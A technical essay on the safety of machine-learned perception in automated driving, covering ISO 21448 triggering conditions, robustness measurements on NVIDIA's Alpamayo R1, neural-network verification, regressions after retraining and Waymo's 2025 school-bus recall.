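Other methods start from an ontology of driving scenarios, which is an organised list of things that can vary in the vehicle's surroundings, such as rain, road surfaces and the behaviour of other drivers. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) adds potential triggering conditions to such an ontology, generates test cases from it, and compares the function's performance with and without each condition. The comparison also shows the level at which a condition starts to affect performance. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues look for the triggering conditions of a collision-avoidance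 function on a mobile platform that combines real hardware with simulation.

Even ten conditions with three settings each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by requiring only that every pair of settings occur together at least once, which takes about 15 well-chosen tests. But those tests may miss a failure that needs three particular settings together, and they leave out any condition the developers didn't list.

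A study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA shows what a full analysis produces. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied the 2019 version of ISO 21448 to a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur", which drives on its own but needs a driver ready to take over. They used STPA together with an analysis of known sensor and algorithm limits, and did no simulation or road testing. They identified four vehicle-level hazards, such as leaving the lane or moving into an occupied one, and derived five safety goals. They also listed 126 possible countermeasures and 81 potential "triggering events", the 2019 term:

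| Where the event arises | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 10 | Lane markings have low contrast with the road |
| Radar | 6 | A film of water covers the antenna |
| Satellite positioning and maps | 4 | The map is out of date |
| Algorithms | 35 | The software misjudges the free space in the next lane |
| System as a whole | 4 | Worn tyres change how the car responds |
| Controls and driver monitoring | 12 | The system misjudges the driver's attention |
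| Driver | 10 | The driver tries to use the system outside its ODD |

Most of the camera and radar entries describe conditions a tester could set up on a track, but many of the algorithm entries only restate the error. For example, the entry about free space doesn't explain why the software would misjudge it, so in the terms of the 2022 standard it describes an output insufficiency without a triggering condition. This gap is serious because the algorithms account for 35 of the 59 events that don't involve the driver or the controls.

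Some algorithm entries are more useful, such as skid marks that the software mistakes for lane lines. Becker and colleagues also used the coding categories of the US database of fatal crashes to compile 210 scenario variables. Through the database, they identified a scenario in which a car follows an erratic driver because the lane markings are unclear. Crash records can supply conditions that engineers wouldn't think of, but the records mostly describe what causes human drivers to crash, and networks may have quite different weaknesses.

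It is also hard to decide how specific an entry should be. The 2019 document mentioned heavy woollen coats, which can affect ultrasonic sensors, where it could have said "soft material". Becker and colleagues show that their entry on low-contrast lane markings could be split into narrower ones, such as raised reflective studs, markings just after a change from asphalt to concrete, and short markings in roadworks. A general entry covers more situations, but a tester can't work out from it what to build, and the number of possible specific entries is almost endless.

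### Weaknesses that nobody can derive

Engineers can often work out a radar's triggering conditions from physics or geometry. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view, so it detects a slower vehicle ahead late when the road curves.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate for the long-range radar on Uber's test car, which had a range of 180 metres and a 20-degree field of view. On a bend of radius R, a vehicle at a distance s along the road appears at an angle of s/(2R) radians from straight ahead. The radar covers 10 degrees, or about 0.175 radians, to each side, so it can detect vehicles only up to

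s = 2 × R × 0.175

On a bend with a 300-metre radius, this distance is 105 metres. An engineer can calculate it for every bend before anyone builds the car, and can either add a radar with a wider field of view or limit the speed.

Engineers can only guess at a perception network's weaknesses and test for them, because training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the right answers in the examples, including patterns that a person would ignore. If most pedestrians in the training images stand on pavements, the network may come to depend on the pavement and miss someone on a motorway. It may also depend on the texture of clothing where a person would look at the outline of the body.

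Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate conditions that affect a system's input from those that affect whether its behaviour leads to harm. For a camera-based system, road grip affects only whether harm results, while the presence of an obstacle affects both. The obstacle's colour affects only the image, and may be why the network missed the obstacle. Any visible detail could therefore cause a camera network to fail, including colour, which an engineer looking for weaknesses in a radar can usually ignore.

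Some candidate triggering conditions are invisible to the human eye. A very simple classifier might multiply each of the three million numbers in an image by a weight and add up the results. If somebody changes every number by a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are equal in size, the deliberate change has about √3,000,000 ≈ 1,700 times the typical effect of the random one. Deep networks are more complicated, but near a given image they often behave enough like this sum for an imperceptible change to reverse their answer. A list of weather and road conditions would not include such a change, and tests with random noise would almost never find it.

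*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts the SOTIF chain to trained models. Limits of the training data or the model's architecture cause an insufficiency in the model. Certain inputs expose the insufficiency and produce an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure if later processing, such as a plausibility check, doesn't compensate for it.

Burton starts from a requirement in the form of a contract. For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A, the output M(i) of the system must satisfy the guarantee G:

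for all i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For a pedestrian detector, the guarantee could be that the system correctly detects each pedestrian within a critical distance at least once in any sequence of N images. Nobody can prove this for all possible images, so Burton instead requires the guarantee to hold with at least a specified probability among the inputs that satisfy the assumptions. This probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs.

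An excerpt from Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector shows how the errors and their causes fit together:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure in development | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | The network is sensitive to minor changes in the input | Training on deliberately altered images | Certificates of robustness |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | The specification is incomplete | A balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
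| False alarm | Lack of generalisation | Conditions have shifted since training | None | Detection of out-of-distribution inputs |

The analysis helps developers choose countermeasures, but it has no column for conditions on the road. Burton applies the term "triggering condition" to the inputs themselves, whereas ISO defines it as a condition of a scenario. Burton's usage makes the chain fit any network, because some input always produces the error. But it also makes the concept much less useful in practice, because developers can exclude heavy rain from an ODD but not an individual image. Burton does recommend searching for describable conditions by systematically covering an ontology of the operating domain and by altering inputs to provoke errors.

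Safety engineers also work from lists of "safety concerns", which are known general weaknesses of deep networks. Typical entries are brittleness, unreliable confidence values and training data that represent the road poorly. Developers argue that they have reduced each concern sufficiently. They can start this work before they know any triggering conditions, but they can address every concern on the list and still not know where a particular network will fail.

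ISO 21448 gives guidance on machine learning in Annex D.2, but the annex is informative and sets no requirements. In December 2024 ISO published a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It gives developers a more complete process that covers both faults and output insufficiencies of AI components, and it includes guidance on datasets, safety analysis and monitoring after release.

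### From groups of errors to conditions

Developers can also work backwards from a network's mistakes. They run it on a large labelled dataset, collect the errors and look for something the images have in common. Machine-learning researchers call this slice discovery. Many methods use the network's internal activations, which represent each image as a list of numbers. Images that the network processes in similar ways have similar lists, so a program can find clusters with an unusually high error rate. A person then looks at the images in each cluster and tries to name what they share.

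*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) combines statistics with expert judgement. The researchers represent perception performance under triggering conditions with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. They use hypothesis tests to help select scenes for experts to examine. The experts suggest conditions missing from the model, and the researchers add these and test again.

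For example, if the known conditions predict that a detector will miss 5 per cent of pedestrians, it should miss about 10 in a group of 200 images. If it misses 22, the probability of a result at least this bad by chance is below one in a thousand, provided that the images are independent, which consecutive video frames are not. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. A developer who tests 5,000 groups at a threshold of one in a thousand should expect about five even if nothing is wrong, and therefore needs to confirm any flagged group on new images.

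A group of similar failures is at first only a sign of a "potential triggering condition", ISO's term for a condition whose link to hazardous behaviour has not been established. If a detector often misses pedestrians near bus shelters, for example, the cause could be reflections in the glass, posters of people, or the shelter hiding the pedestrians' legs. Developers can test each possible cause by adding it alone to otherwise identical simulated scenes. If reflections raise the miss rate, and the misses last long enough to delay braking dangerously, reflections are a triggering condition.

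Sometimes the images in a group have no common feature that a person can describe. Such a group is evidence of a performance insufficiency, but it doesn't qualify as a triggering condition because nobody can state which condition of the scenario is responsible. Developers can't exclude the group from the ODD or send a test driver to look for it, but they can still collect similar images for training or build a runtime monitor that detects similar activations.

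## Measuring where a network's performance becomes unsafe

A safety case that sets out a system's limits in words has difficulty covering a failure that nobody can describe. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) argues that this mismatch goes well beyond a few odd cases. People describe an operating domain in terms of roads, weather and other traffic, but a network works on arrays of numbers, so its actual operating domain may be quite different. Fog that makes driving hard for people may be harmless to a particular network, while street art that wouldn't trouble them may be dangerous to a car. The paper shows a painted building that the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus.

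Written domains work well for physical components. Engineers build a part for a range of temperatures, and a simple sensor shows when the temperature leaves that range. A human operator also understands the conditions in much the same way as the designers. Ryan and McDermid argue that autonomous systems built on machine learning have neither advantage. They expect that a stricter ODD, more edge cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes" and may give developers false confidence.

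Ryan and McDermid propose that developers use the human-written domain to design the network, then examine the trained model to find out where it works. Safety engineers would try to cover any dangerous gap with measures elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the network only if the gap was severe and they had no better remedy, because retraining can change the domain again. Somebody would also have to translate the model's internal representation into an approximation of the real world. Theirs is a short position paper without experiments, and they admit they don't know how feasible the approach is.

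### The inputs a model gets right

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the network's actual domain a formal definition, which they call the model's scope. If f(x) is the network's answer for an input x and Ω(x) is the right answer, the scope is

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

In tasks such as locating a runway, a model's output is almost never exactly right, so *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* requires only that the model be acceptably accurate on the input x.

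A network's scope can include inputs unlike its training data and exclude inputs that resemble it. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test pictures for a small image classifier. The classifier was right on 93.7 per cent of the originals, 80.4 per cent at twice the brightness, 55.2 per cent at three times and 37.9 per cent at four times. One picture of a cat stayed in scope even at the highest setting, although the training set contained nothing so bright. One picture of a frog was out of scope even unaltered. A network with different weights would probably have a different scope on the same pictures.

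Developers can't use this definition to draw a boundary in advance, because checking whether an input is in scope requires knowing the right answer. They have right answers for labelled test images but not for what the camera records on the road. The scope, which is a set of images, also doesn't match the set of conditions that makes up an ODD, because a condition such as "rainfall up to 4 mm per hour" covers some images that the network gets right and others that it gets wrong. Developers can measure how the average error changes as a condition gets worse, but they then have to choose how much error is too much.

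### Noise limits for a driving model

In *When and How Severely* (June 2026), NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj made this kind of measurement on Alpamayo R1, the company's driving model with 10 billion parameters. The model takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and plans a path of 64 points for the next 6.4 seconds. It also writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

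The researchers ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving clips, first unaltered and then under eight perturbations, which gave 15,968 clip-perturbation pairs. Four of the perturbations darkened the images to 0.4 times their brightness, brightened them to 1.6 times, added light fog (visibility of about 500 metres) or added dense fog (about 100 metres). The other four added random noise with a standard deviation σ of 10, 30, 50 or 70, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. A σ of 10 is typical of a camera sensor, and 70 represents severe amplification in low light.

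The error is the average distance between the planned points and the path that the recorded car actually took. On unaltered clips it was 2.00 metres, against 6.32 metres for a simple rule that continues straight ahead at constant speed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj allowed the error to rise by up to 15 per cent:

mean error with noise < 1.15 × mean error without noise

In an earlier paper on the same clips, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, reported errors of 2.01, 2.07, 2.16 and 2.30 metres at the four noise levels. The limit for all driving together is therefore σ ≤ 50, because the model stays within the budget at 50 but not at 70. The later paper calculates a separate limit for each type of scenario:

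| Scenario | Clips | Highest σ within budget | 95% interval for that σ | Share of changed-explanation failures in the two worst bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% |
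| Nudging right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 13.6% |

Six of these types have at least 30 clips, and four of them stay within the budget at σ = 70, the strongest noise in the test. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit of 50 is needlessly strict for those four.

The last column shows how bad the failures are. A perturbation changed the wording of the model's explanation in 5,443 pairs, about a third of the total. In those pairs the planned path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres where the explanation stayed the same. These distances are large because they combine all 64 points. If every point moves by d, the combined figure is √64 × d, or 8d, so an average of 21.8 metres corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 metres at each point.

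The researchers fitted a mixture of bell curves to the combined distances, found that six curves fit best, and treated each as a band of severity. The mildest band averages 5.3 metres. The two worst average 76 and 124 metres, or about 10 and 16 metres per point, and contain about 5 per cent of the changed-explanation pairs.

They propose an envelope with two entries for each scenario s: the noise level σ\*(s) at which the model is still within its error budget, and the share P(s) of changed-explanation failures in the two worst bands. The model passes in that scenario if

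σ ≤ σ\*(s) and P(s) ≤ π\*

where π\* is a limit that somebody still has to derive from an acceptable level of risk. Stop-signal scenes show why both entries matter. They tolerate more noise than lane keeping but have about four times the share of severe failures. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights and stop signs stand out well enough to survive noise, but that when the model does switch between stopping and going, the path changes a lot. Lane keeping depends on subtler cues and produces smaller errors.

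### How firm the limits are

The difference between 50 and 70 is much less reliable than it looks in the table. On the 1,558 clips that belong to a named scenario, the mean error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres and the budget was 2.209 metres, so the model failed by 5 millimetres. If the researchers had tested levels between 50 and 70, they would probably have found an overall limit just below 70, and most of the gap between that limit and those of the four tolerant scenarios would have disappeared.

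The intervals in the table come from recalculating each limit on 10,000 random redraws of the clips, the method that Valot and colleagues used for their helicopter weight estimator. For all six well-sampled scenarios, the interval contains both 50 and 70. The limit reached 70 in just over half of the redraws for stop-signal scenes (56 per cent) and intersections (58 per cent), and in 87 per cent for passing. For right turns it reached 70 in 97.5 per cent of redraws, but the error there fell when noise was added, which the researchers attribute to the small sample.

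A percentage budget also favours scenarios in which the model is already inaccurate. In stop-signal scenes, the error without noise is 2.47 metres, so the budget allows an increase of 0.37 metres. *Lost in Fog* reports a maximum increase of 0.36 metres in those scenes, so they pass. In vehicle-following scenes, the error without noise is 1.75 metres and the budget allows an increase of only 0.26 metres, so an increase of 0.34 metres fails. The higher limit for stop signals is therefore partly due to their larger allowance.

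The difference in severity is larger and harder to attribute to chance: about 71 of 602 failures in stop-signal scenes were severe, compared with 13 of 450 in lane keeping. However, P(s) ignores how often explanations change, so a model whose explanation changed once in a thousand clips could get the same P(s) as one whose explanation changed in every clip. This makes little difference here, because explanations changed in about 25 per cent of stop-signal pairs and 26 per cent of lane-keeping pairs. These similar rates also cast some doubt on the researchers' view that failures in stop-signal scenes are rare.

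Distance is also a poor substitute for harm. A car that stops at a green light may deviate from the right path by as many metres as one that drives through a red light. A lane-keeping error of one metre can put a car in front of a lorry. The study has no data on collisions, near misses or broken traffic rules, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe their severity bands only as a proxy. *Lost in Fog* says that a combined deviation of more than 5 metres is enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but if 5 metres is spread evenly over 64 points, the deviation at each point is only about 0.6 metres.

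The perturbations are synthetic as well. The program adds noise to each image independently, whereas a real camera's defects persist from one frame to the next. The car in the recording also doesn't respond to the model's plan, so an early mistake can't lead to worse ones. Both authors work for NVIDIA, which developed the model and supplied the dataset, and the clip annotations are internal to the company. The model and dataset are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests, but these results cover only one model on one dataset.

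Even so, the study partly supports Ryan and McDermid. Dense fog, an obvious item for an ODD, raised the mean error by only 0.09 metres, well within the budget. But it also changed 34 per cent of the explanations, so the small change in the average doesn't show that fog is harmless, because some plans may have moved closer to the recorded path while others moved away.

People had also thought of all eight perturbations beforehand, so a test like this would not have found the street art. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, come closer to examining the model itself. They trained a network to locate the corners of a runway and broke down its internal activations into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as "content" if it appeared about equally often in images from four different simulators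 and satellite services, and as "style" if it was concentrated in some of them. About 82 per cent of the final layer's reliance was on content patterns, such as runway edges and threshold markings.

This is evidence that the network relies more on the runway than on the look of a particular simulator. However, a second network trained from scratch scored 80 per cent, even though its average error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first, so the score didn't distinguish the better network from the worse one. Valentin and colleagues say that nobody can yet fully explain how a deep network reaches its decisions.

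### Proof over a whole region

Measurements only cover the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input in a region, as Valot and colleagues did for numerical overflow. A common property for image classifiers is local robustness. A network is robust around an image x, up to a distance δ, if

for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

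The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image. The condition therefore requires the same answer for every image x′ whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most δ. Mathematicians call this set a ball around x.

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft computers, and explored replacing it with 45 small networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

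Each network contains 300 units that compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. If an analyst knew which units were at zero, the rest of the network would be a linear function, and standard methods could check it quickly. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that splits a unit into its two cases, zero or not, only when it has to. It often needed to split only about a tenth of the units.

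Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, each over a region of flight conditions. They proved, for example, that none of 42 networks would advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. For another property, the algorithm found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. Some checks ran out of time, and one proof took 50 hours. Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out an error between the tested points.

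Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed, so they could not completely guarantee their proofs. The proofs also cover what the networks advise, but not whether an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. The regions did have a clear meaning, because the five inputs are the same quantities an engineer would use to describe an encounter. A statement about the network's inputs is therefore also a statement about conditions in the air.

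### Why a proof about pixels doesn't cover snow

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool in the main part of the competition settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

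This success rate does not apply to networks in cars, because participants vote on which problems count towards the main score and researchers often simplify the networks to make verification possible. One object detector has a much smaller core than the original and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Two transformer image classifiers have only two or three layers and are right on about 60 per cent of small test pictures. The largest network, which contributes 18 problems, has 138 million parameters, about a seventieth as many as Alpamayo R1. The tools can also be wrong. The one in fourth place gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner gave only one.

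Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. In one of the 2026 examples, a classifier with δ = 2/255 was right on 84 per cent of test pictures, and the winning tool could prove robustness around a correct answer for 66 per cent. A similar network trained for δ = 8/255 was right on 57 per cent, and the tool could prove robustness for 35 per cent.

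These balls are tiny compared with the changes that weather can make to an image. A digital image typically stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so δ = 8/255 lets every value rise or fall by eight steps. A white snowflake in front of a dark coat might change some values by 200. The snowy image is then outside the ball, so the proof doesn't cover it and the network may miss the pedestrian. The condition also requires only that the answer stay the same, so a network that misses the pedestrian in the original image can still meet it by missing her in every other image in the ball.

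Enlarging the ball until it contains snow doesn't work either, because a ball that large also contains images in which nothing of the original scene is left. At δ = 128/255, a plain mid-grey image lies in the ball around every possible picture, because no value is more than 128 steps from the middle of the scale. The same grey image is therefore in the ball around a picture with a pedestrian and the ball around a picture of an empty road. The network can give the grey image only one label, so if it labels the two pictures differently, it can't be robust around both.

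Researchers make more progress when they describe the change physically, as in the ACAS Xu case. In one set of competition problems, the tools check whether a classifier gives the same classification when an indoor camera moves or turns. However, the tools still work with a range of values for each pixel, and the movements are minute, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another approach puts a second network, a generator, in front of the one under test. In one set of problems, the generator turns five numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead. One number sets the distance to the vehicle, and the other four control the surroundings. The network under test then estimates the distance from the picture. A proof over a range of the five numbers covers every picture the generator can make from numbers in that range, including pictures whose pixels differ greatly.

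Developers could in principle train a generator for snow, with inputs for the density of the snowfall and the size of the flakes. A proof would then cover all the snow that the generator can produce, but not slush on the lens if the generator never produces it. Developers would still have to measure how well the generated snow represents real snow by comparing it with images recorded in real snow.

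## Known and unknown unsafe scenarios when the system is learned

A team that tests its detector on generated snow but never thinks of slush on the lens has a gap in its knowledge, and its car may have a dangerous weakness as well. ISO 21448 treats these as separate questions. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers have identified them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| Area | Known to the developers? | Hazardous? | What the developers want |
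|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | To enlarge it |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | To shrink it by changing the car or its use |
| 3 | No | Yes | To shrink it by finding its scenarios or improving the car |
| 4 | No | No | To move its scenarios into Area 1 where practical |

An area's risk depends on how often its scenarios occur, not only on how many it contains. One Area 2 scenario that happens on every commute can cause more harm than a thousand Area 3 scenarios that each happen once a decade. Developers therefore don't have to empty either area, but they must show that the remaining risk is reasonable. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, which summarises a draft of the standard, bases this argument on proof that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and on a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown unsafe ones. Developers need statistics to show that this likelihood is low enough.

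Clause 8 of ISO 21448 covers changes that reduce risk. Developers can improve the system, restrict the function, hand control to a person or take measures against misuse. Under Clause 10, they test sensing, planning, actuation and the whole system in known scenarios. Clause 11 deals with unknown scenarios and Clause 13 with monitoring after release. A hazardous scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 when developers find it, then to Area 1 after a successful change to the car.

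### A loading ramp in a traffic jam

Suppose a company is developing a function that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and stops 3 metres behind the vehicle ahead. On a test drive, that vehicle is a stationary recovery truck with its loading ramp down, extending 3.5 metres behind the truck's body. The detector finds the body but not the thin ramp, so the car would drive half a metre into the ramp if the test driver didn't brake. The car is within its ODD, which allows any kind of vehicle ahead.

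The scenario was in Area 3 until that day. The engineers replay the recording, reproduce the miss in simulation and move the scenario to Area 2. They find that the detector is poor at recognising thin, flat objects. The labelling instructions for the training images also never mentioned ramps, so some labels include them and others don't.

Retraining will take weeks, so the engineers first look for a quicker measure. Having the car hand control to the driver when it detects a lowered ramp won't work, because it can't detect the ramp. The engineers instead make the car stop 5 metres behind every truck, since it recognises trucks well. It now stops 1.5 metres short of the ramp.

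Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, used a similar restriction when its software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while still developing the full remedy.

For the permanent fix, the company collects images of trucks with ramps, corrects the labels and retrains the detector. The engineers set some recordings aside for testing. They check whether the detector locates the end of the ramp, whether the planning software stops in time when given the correct position, and whether the brakes deliver the requested braking. Finally, they run 60 track tests with the whole car. The car passes them all, so the engineers move the scenario to Area 1 and restore the 3-metre gap.

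They also look for related scenarios, such as timber or a ladder sticking out of a van. After release, they monitor customers' cars for sudden braking by drivers behind stationary trucks, and will reopen the case if a cluster appears.

### What sixty passed tests cover

The engineers closed a whole class of scenarios on the strength of 60 members of it. Testers describe scenarios at three levels of detail:

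| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | The situation in words | The car approaches a stationary truck with its ramp down |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Speed 10 to 60 km/h, ramp 1 to 4 metres long, sun 5 to 60 degrees above the horizon |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 40 km/h, 3.5 metres, 20 degrees |

Engineers can only run concrete scenarios, but they make their safety claim about a logical or abstract scenario. To support that claim, they need a reason to believe that the untested cases will turn out like the tested ones.

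For braking, a test at one speed can also cover others. If the software receives the right position and the car stops in time from 60 km/h, it will also stop in time from 40 km/h on the same road, because it needs less distance. A single test of the worst case therefore covers the whole range of speeds. Where the worst case isn't obvious, it helps to have a limit on how fast the result can change. If a car stops with a margin of m metres, and each extra km/h uses up at most K metres of that margin, the test also covers speeds up to m/K km/h higher. With a margin of 1.2 metres and K = 0.1, it covers speeds up to 12 km/h higher.

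Nobody has a useful value of K for the effect of the sun's height on a ramp detector. The detector might find the ramp when the sun is at 20 and 30 degrees but miss it at 24 degrees, when a shadow falls along the ramp's edge. Formal verification provides something like K for changes to individual pixels, but only for changes far smaller than those a moving shadow makes.

Even a concrete scenario leaves much of the image unspecified. The three parameters don't determine the colour of the ramp, the mud on it or the bridge in the background, so two runs of the same concrete scenario can produce different images and different results. Engineers could add more parameters, but ISO notes that only a simulation can contain a complete scene. On a real road, the car's representation of the scene is incomplete and may be wrong.

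If the engineers had drawn their 60 tests at random from the logical scenario, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the car fails in less than about 5 per cent of such cases. This claim about a failure rate is weaker than "known and not hazardous", and it depends on how they drew the tests. Burton points out that a pass rate would be a suitable estimate if every input were equally likely to cause a failure and the sample were large enough. Machine-learning failures don't follow that pattern, so he wants tests that both represent the input space and can reveal failures. These aims conflict, because a test set full of difficult cases no longer represents ordinary driving.

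Burton also expects that for many applications developers will have to reduce the range of scenarios, or accept that the function will be available less often, to make a convincing argument. The company could have kept the 5-metre gap even after retraining. Its claim about ramps of up to 4 metres would then have depended mainly on recognising trucks and on geometry.

### How retraining reopens closed cases

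A year later, the company retrains the detector to recognise motorcycles better. In conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions depend on a changed line of code and concentrate their tests on those. Retraining can change every parameter in a network, so the engineers can't assume that the new detector still recognises ramps.

Better average accuracy doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the old network is wrong on 400 of 10,000 test images and the new one on 300. If both networks are wrong on the same 200 images, the new one has corrected 200 errors and made 100 new ones:

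new errors = errors of the new network − errors both networks make = 300 − 200 = 100

With the same two error rates, the number of new errors could range from 0, if the old network also made all 300 mistakes, to 300, if the two networks share no errors. Developers have to compare the networks' outputs image by image to count them.

Machine-learning researchers call these new errors negative flips. In 2021, a group working on image classifiers proposed "positive-congruent training" to reduce them. The method also rewards the new network during training for matching the old one, especially on examples the old one classified correctly. This makes negative flips less likely, but it applies directly only to the training examples. The company's new network could classify every stored picture of a ramp correctly and still misclassify a ramp in different light that the old network got right.

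If the new detector misses ramps, the scenario is hazardous again, but the company's records still list it in Area 1. It is now effectively an unknown hazard, and engineers have little reason to look for it because they believe they have solved it. They therefore need to tie the evidence for every closed case to a software version and repeat the tests for each new version. Simulation makes this practical for thousands of cases, provided the simulated ramp is realistic enough to reproduce the original failure.

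However, retraining can also remove dangers that nobody has found. The images of ramps may teach the detector to notice timber, ladders and boat trailers too, which a hand-written rule about recovery trucks would not cover. If the detector then handles them correctly, many scenarios move from Area 3 to Area 4.

This is a good argument for retraining, because SOTIF is about the risk to people, not a list of closed cases. Correcting 200 errors while introducing 100 new ones makes the car safer if they are all equally common and equally dangerous, but not if the corrected errors concern pedestrians on distant pavements and the new ones concern pedestrians in the car's path. Developers can check this for labelled images, but they can't see what has improved or worsened in scenarios they don't know about. A sensible policy would be to release the new network only if it performs better overall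 and no serious closed case has reopened, and then to monitor it on the road.

### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo found that a new software release had introduced a dangerous behaviour in its driverless taxis. Every US state requires vehicles to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

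Each part had a reasonable purpose, but combining them created the hazard. Engineers who tested only the new predictions, or only the rule about blocking buses, could easily have missed it. Waymo doesn't state whether the change involved retraining a network, so the case is evidence about updating a driving system rather than about retraining in particular.

The dates in the recall report show how field monitoring worked:

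| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds too early; monitoring picks this up |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and identify the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
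| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo's chief safety officer put the fleet's school-bus encounters at "thousands" a week. If the figure was 2,000 a week in autumn, 12 citations in nine weeks is one per 1,500 encounters. At that rate, a car would have a 94 per cent chance of passing 100 random test encounters without an error. The real rate of violations was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation, but a modest number of tests could still have missed the problem.

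The fix came eight weeks after the first known event, and restricting operating hours would have been faster. On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon (School Transportation News, *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

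### Whether the fix held

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after 17 November. The Austin district had documented 19 incidents by the time of its letter, according to an email from Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office. Five of these came after 5 November, when Waymo was still installing the fix. CBS News reported a 20th citation by 1 December, and Blad gives a total of 23 incidents by 23 January 2026. That is four more incidents in about nine weeks, compared with 19 in roughly the first three months of the school year. The drop suggests the fix helped, although the later period included the winter holidays.

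The citation counts also suggest more than one cause. The district counted 20 citations in Austin alone by 1 December, while Waymo attributed only 12 to the prediction problem. The other eight or more had either different causes or causes that Waymo hadn't established.

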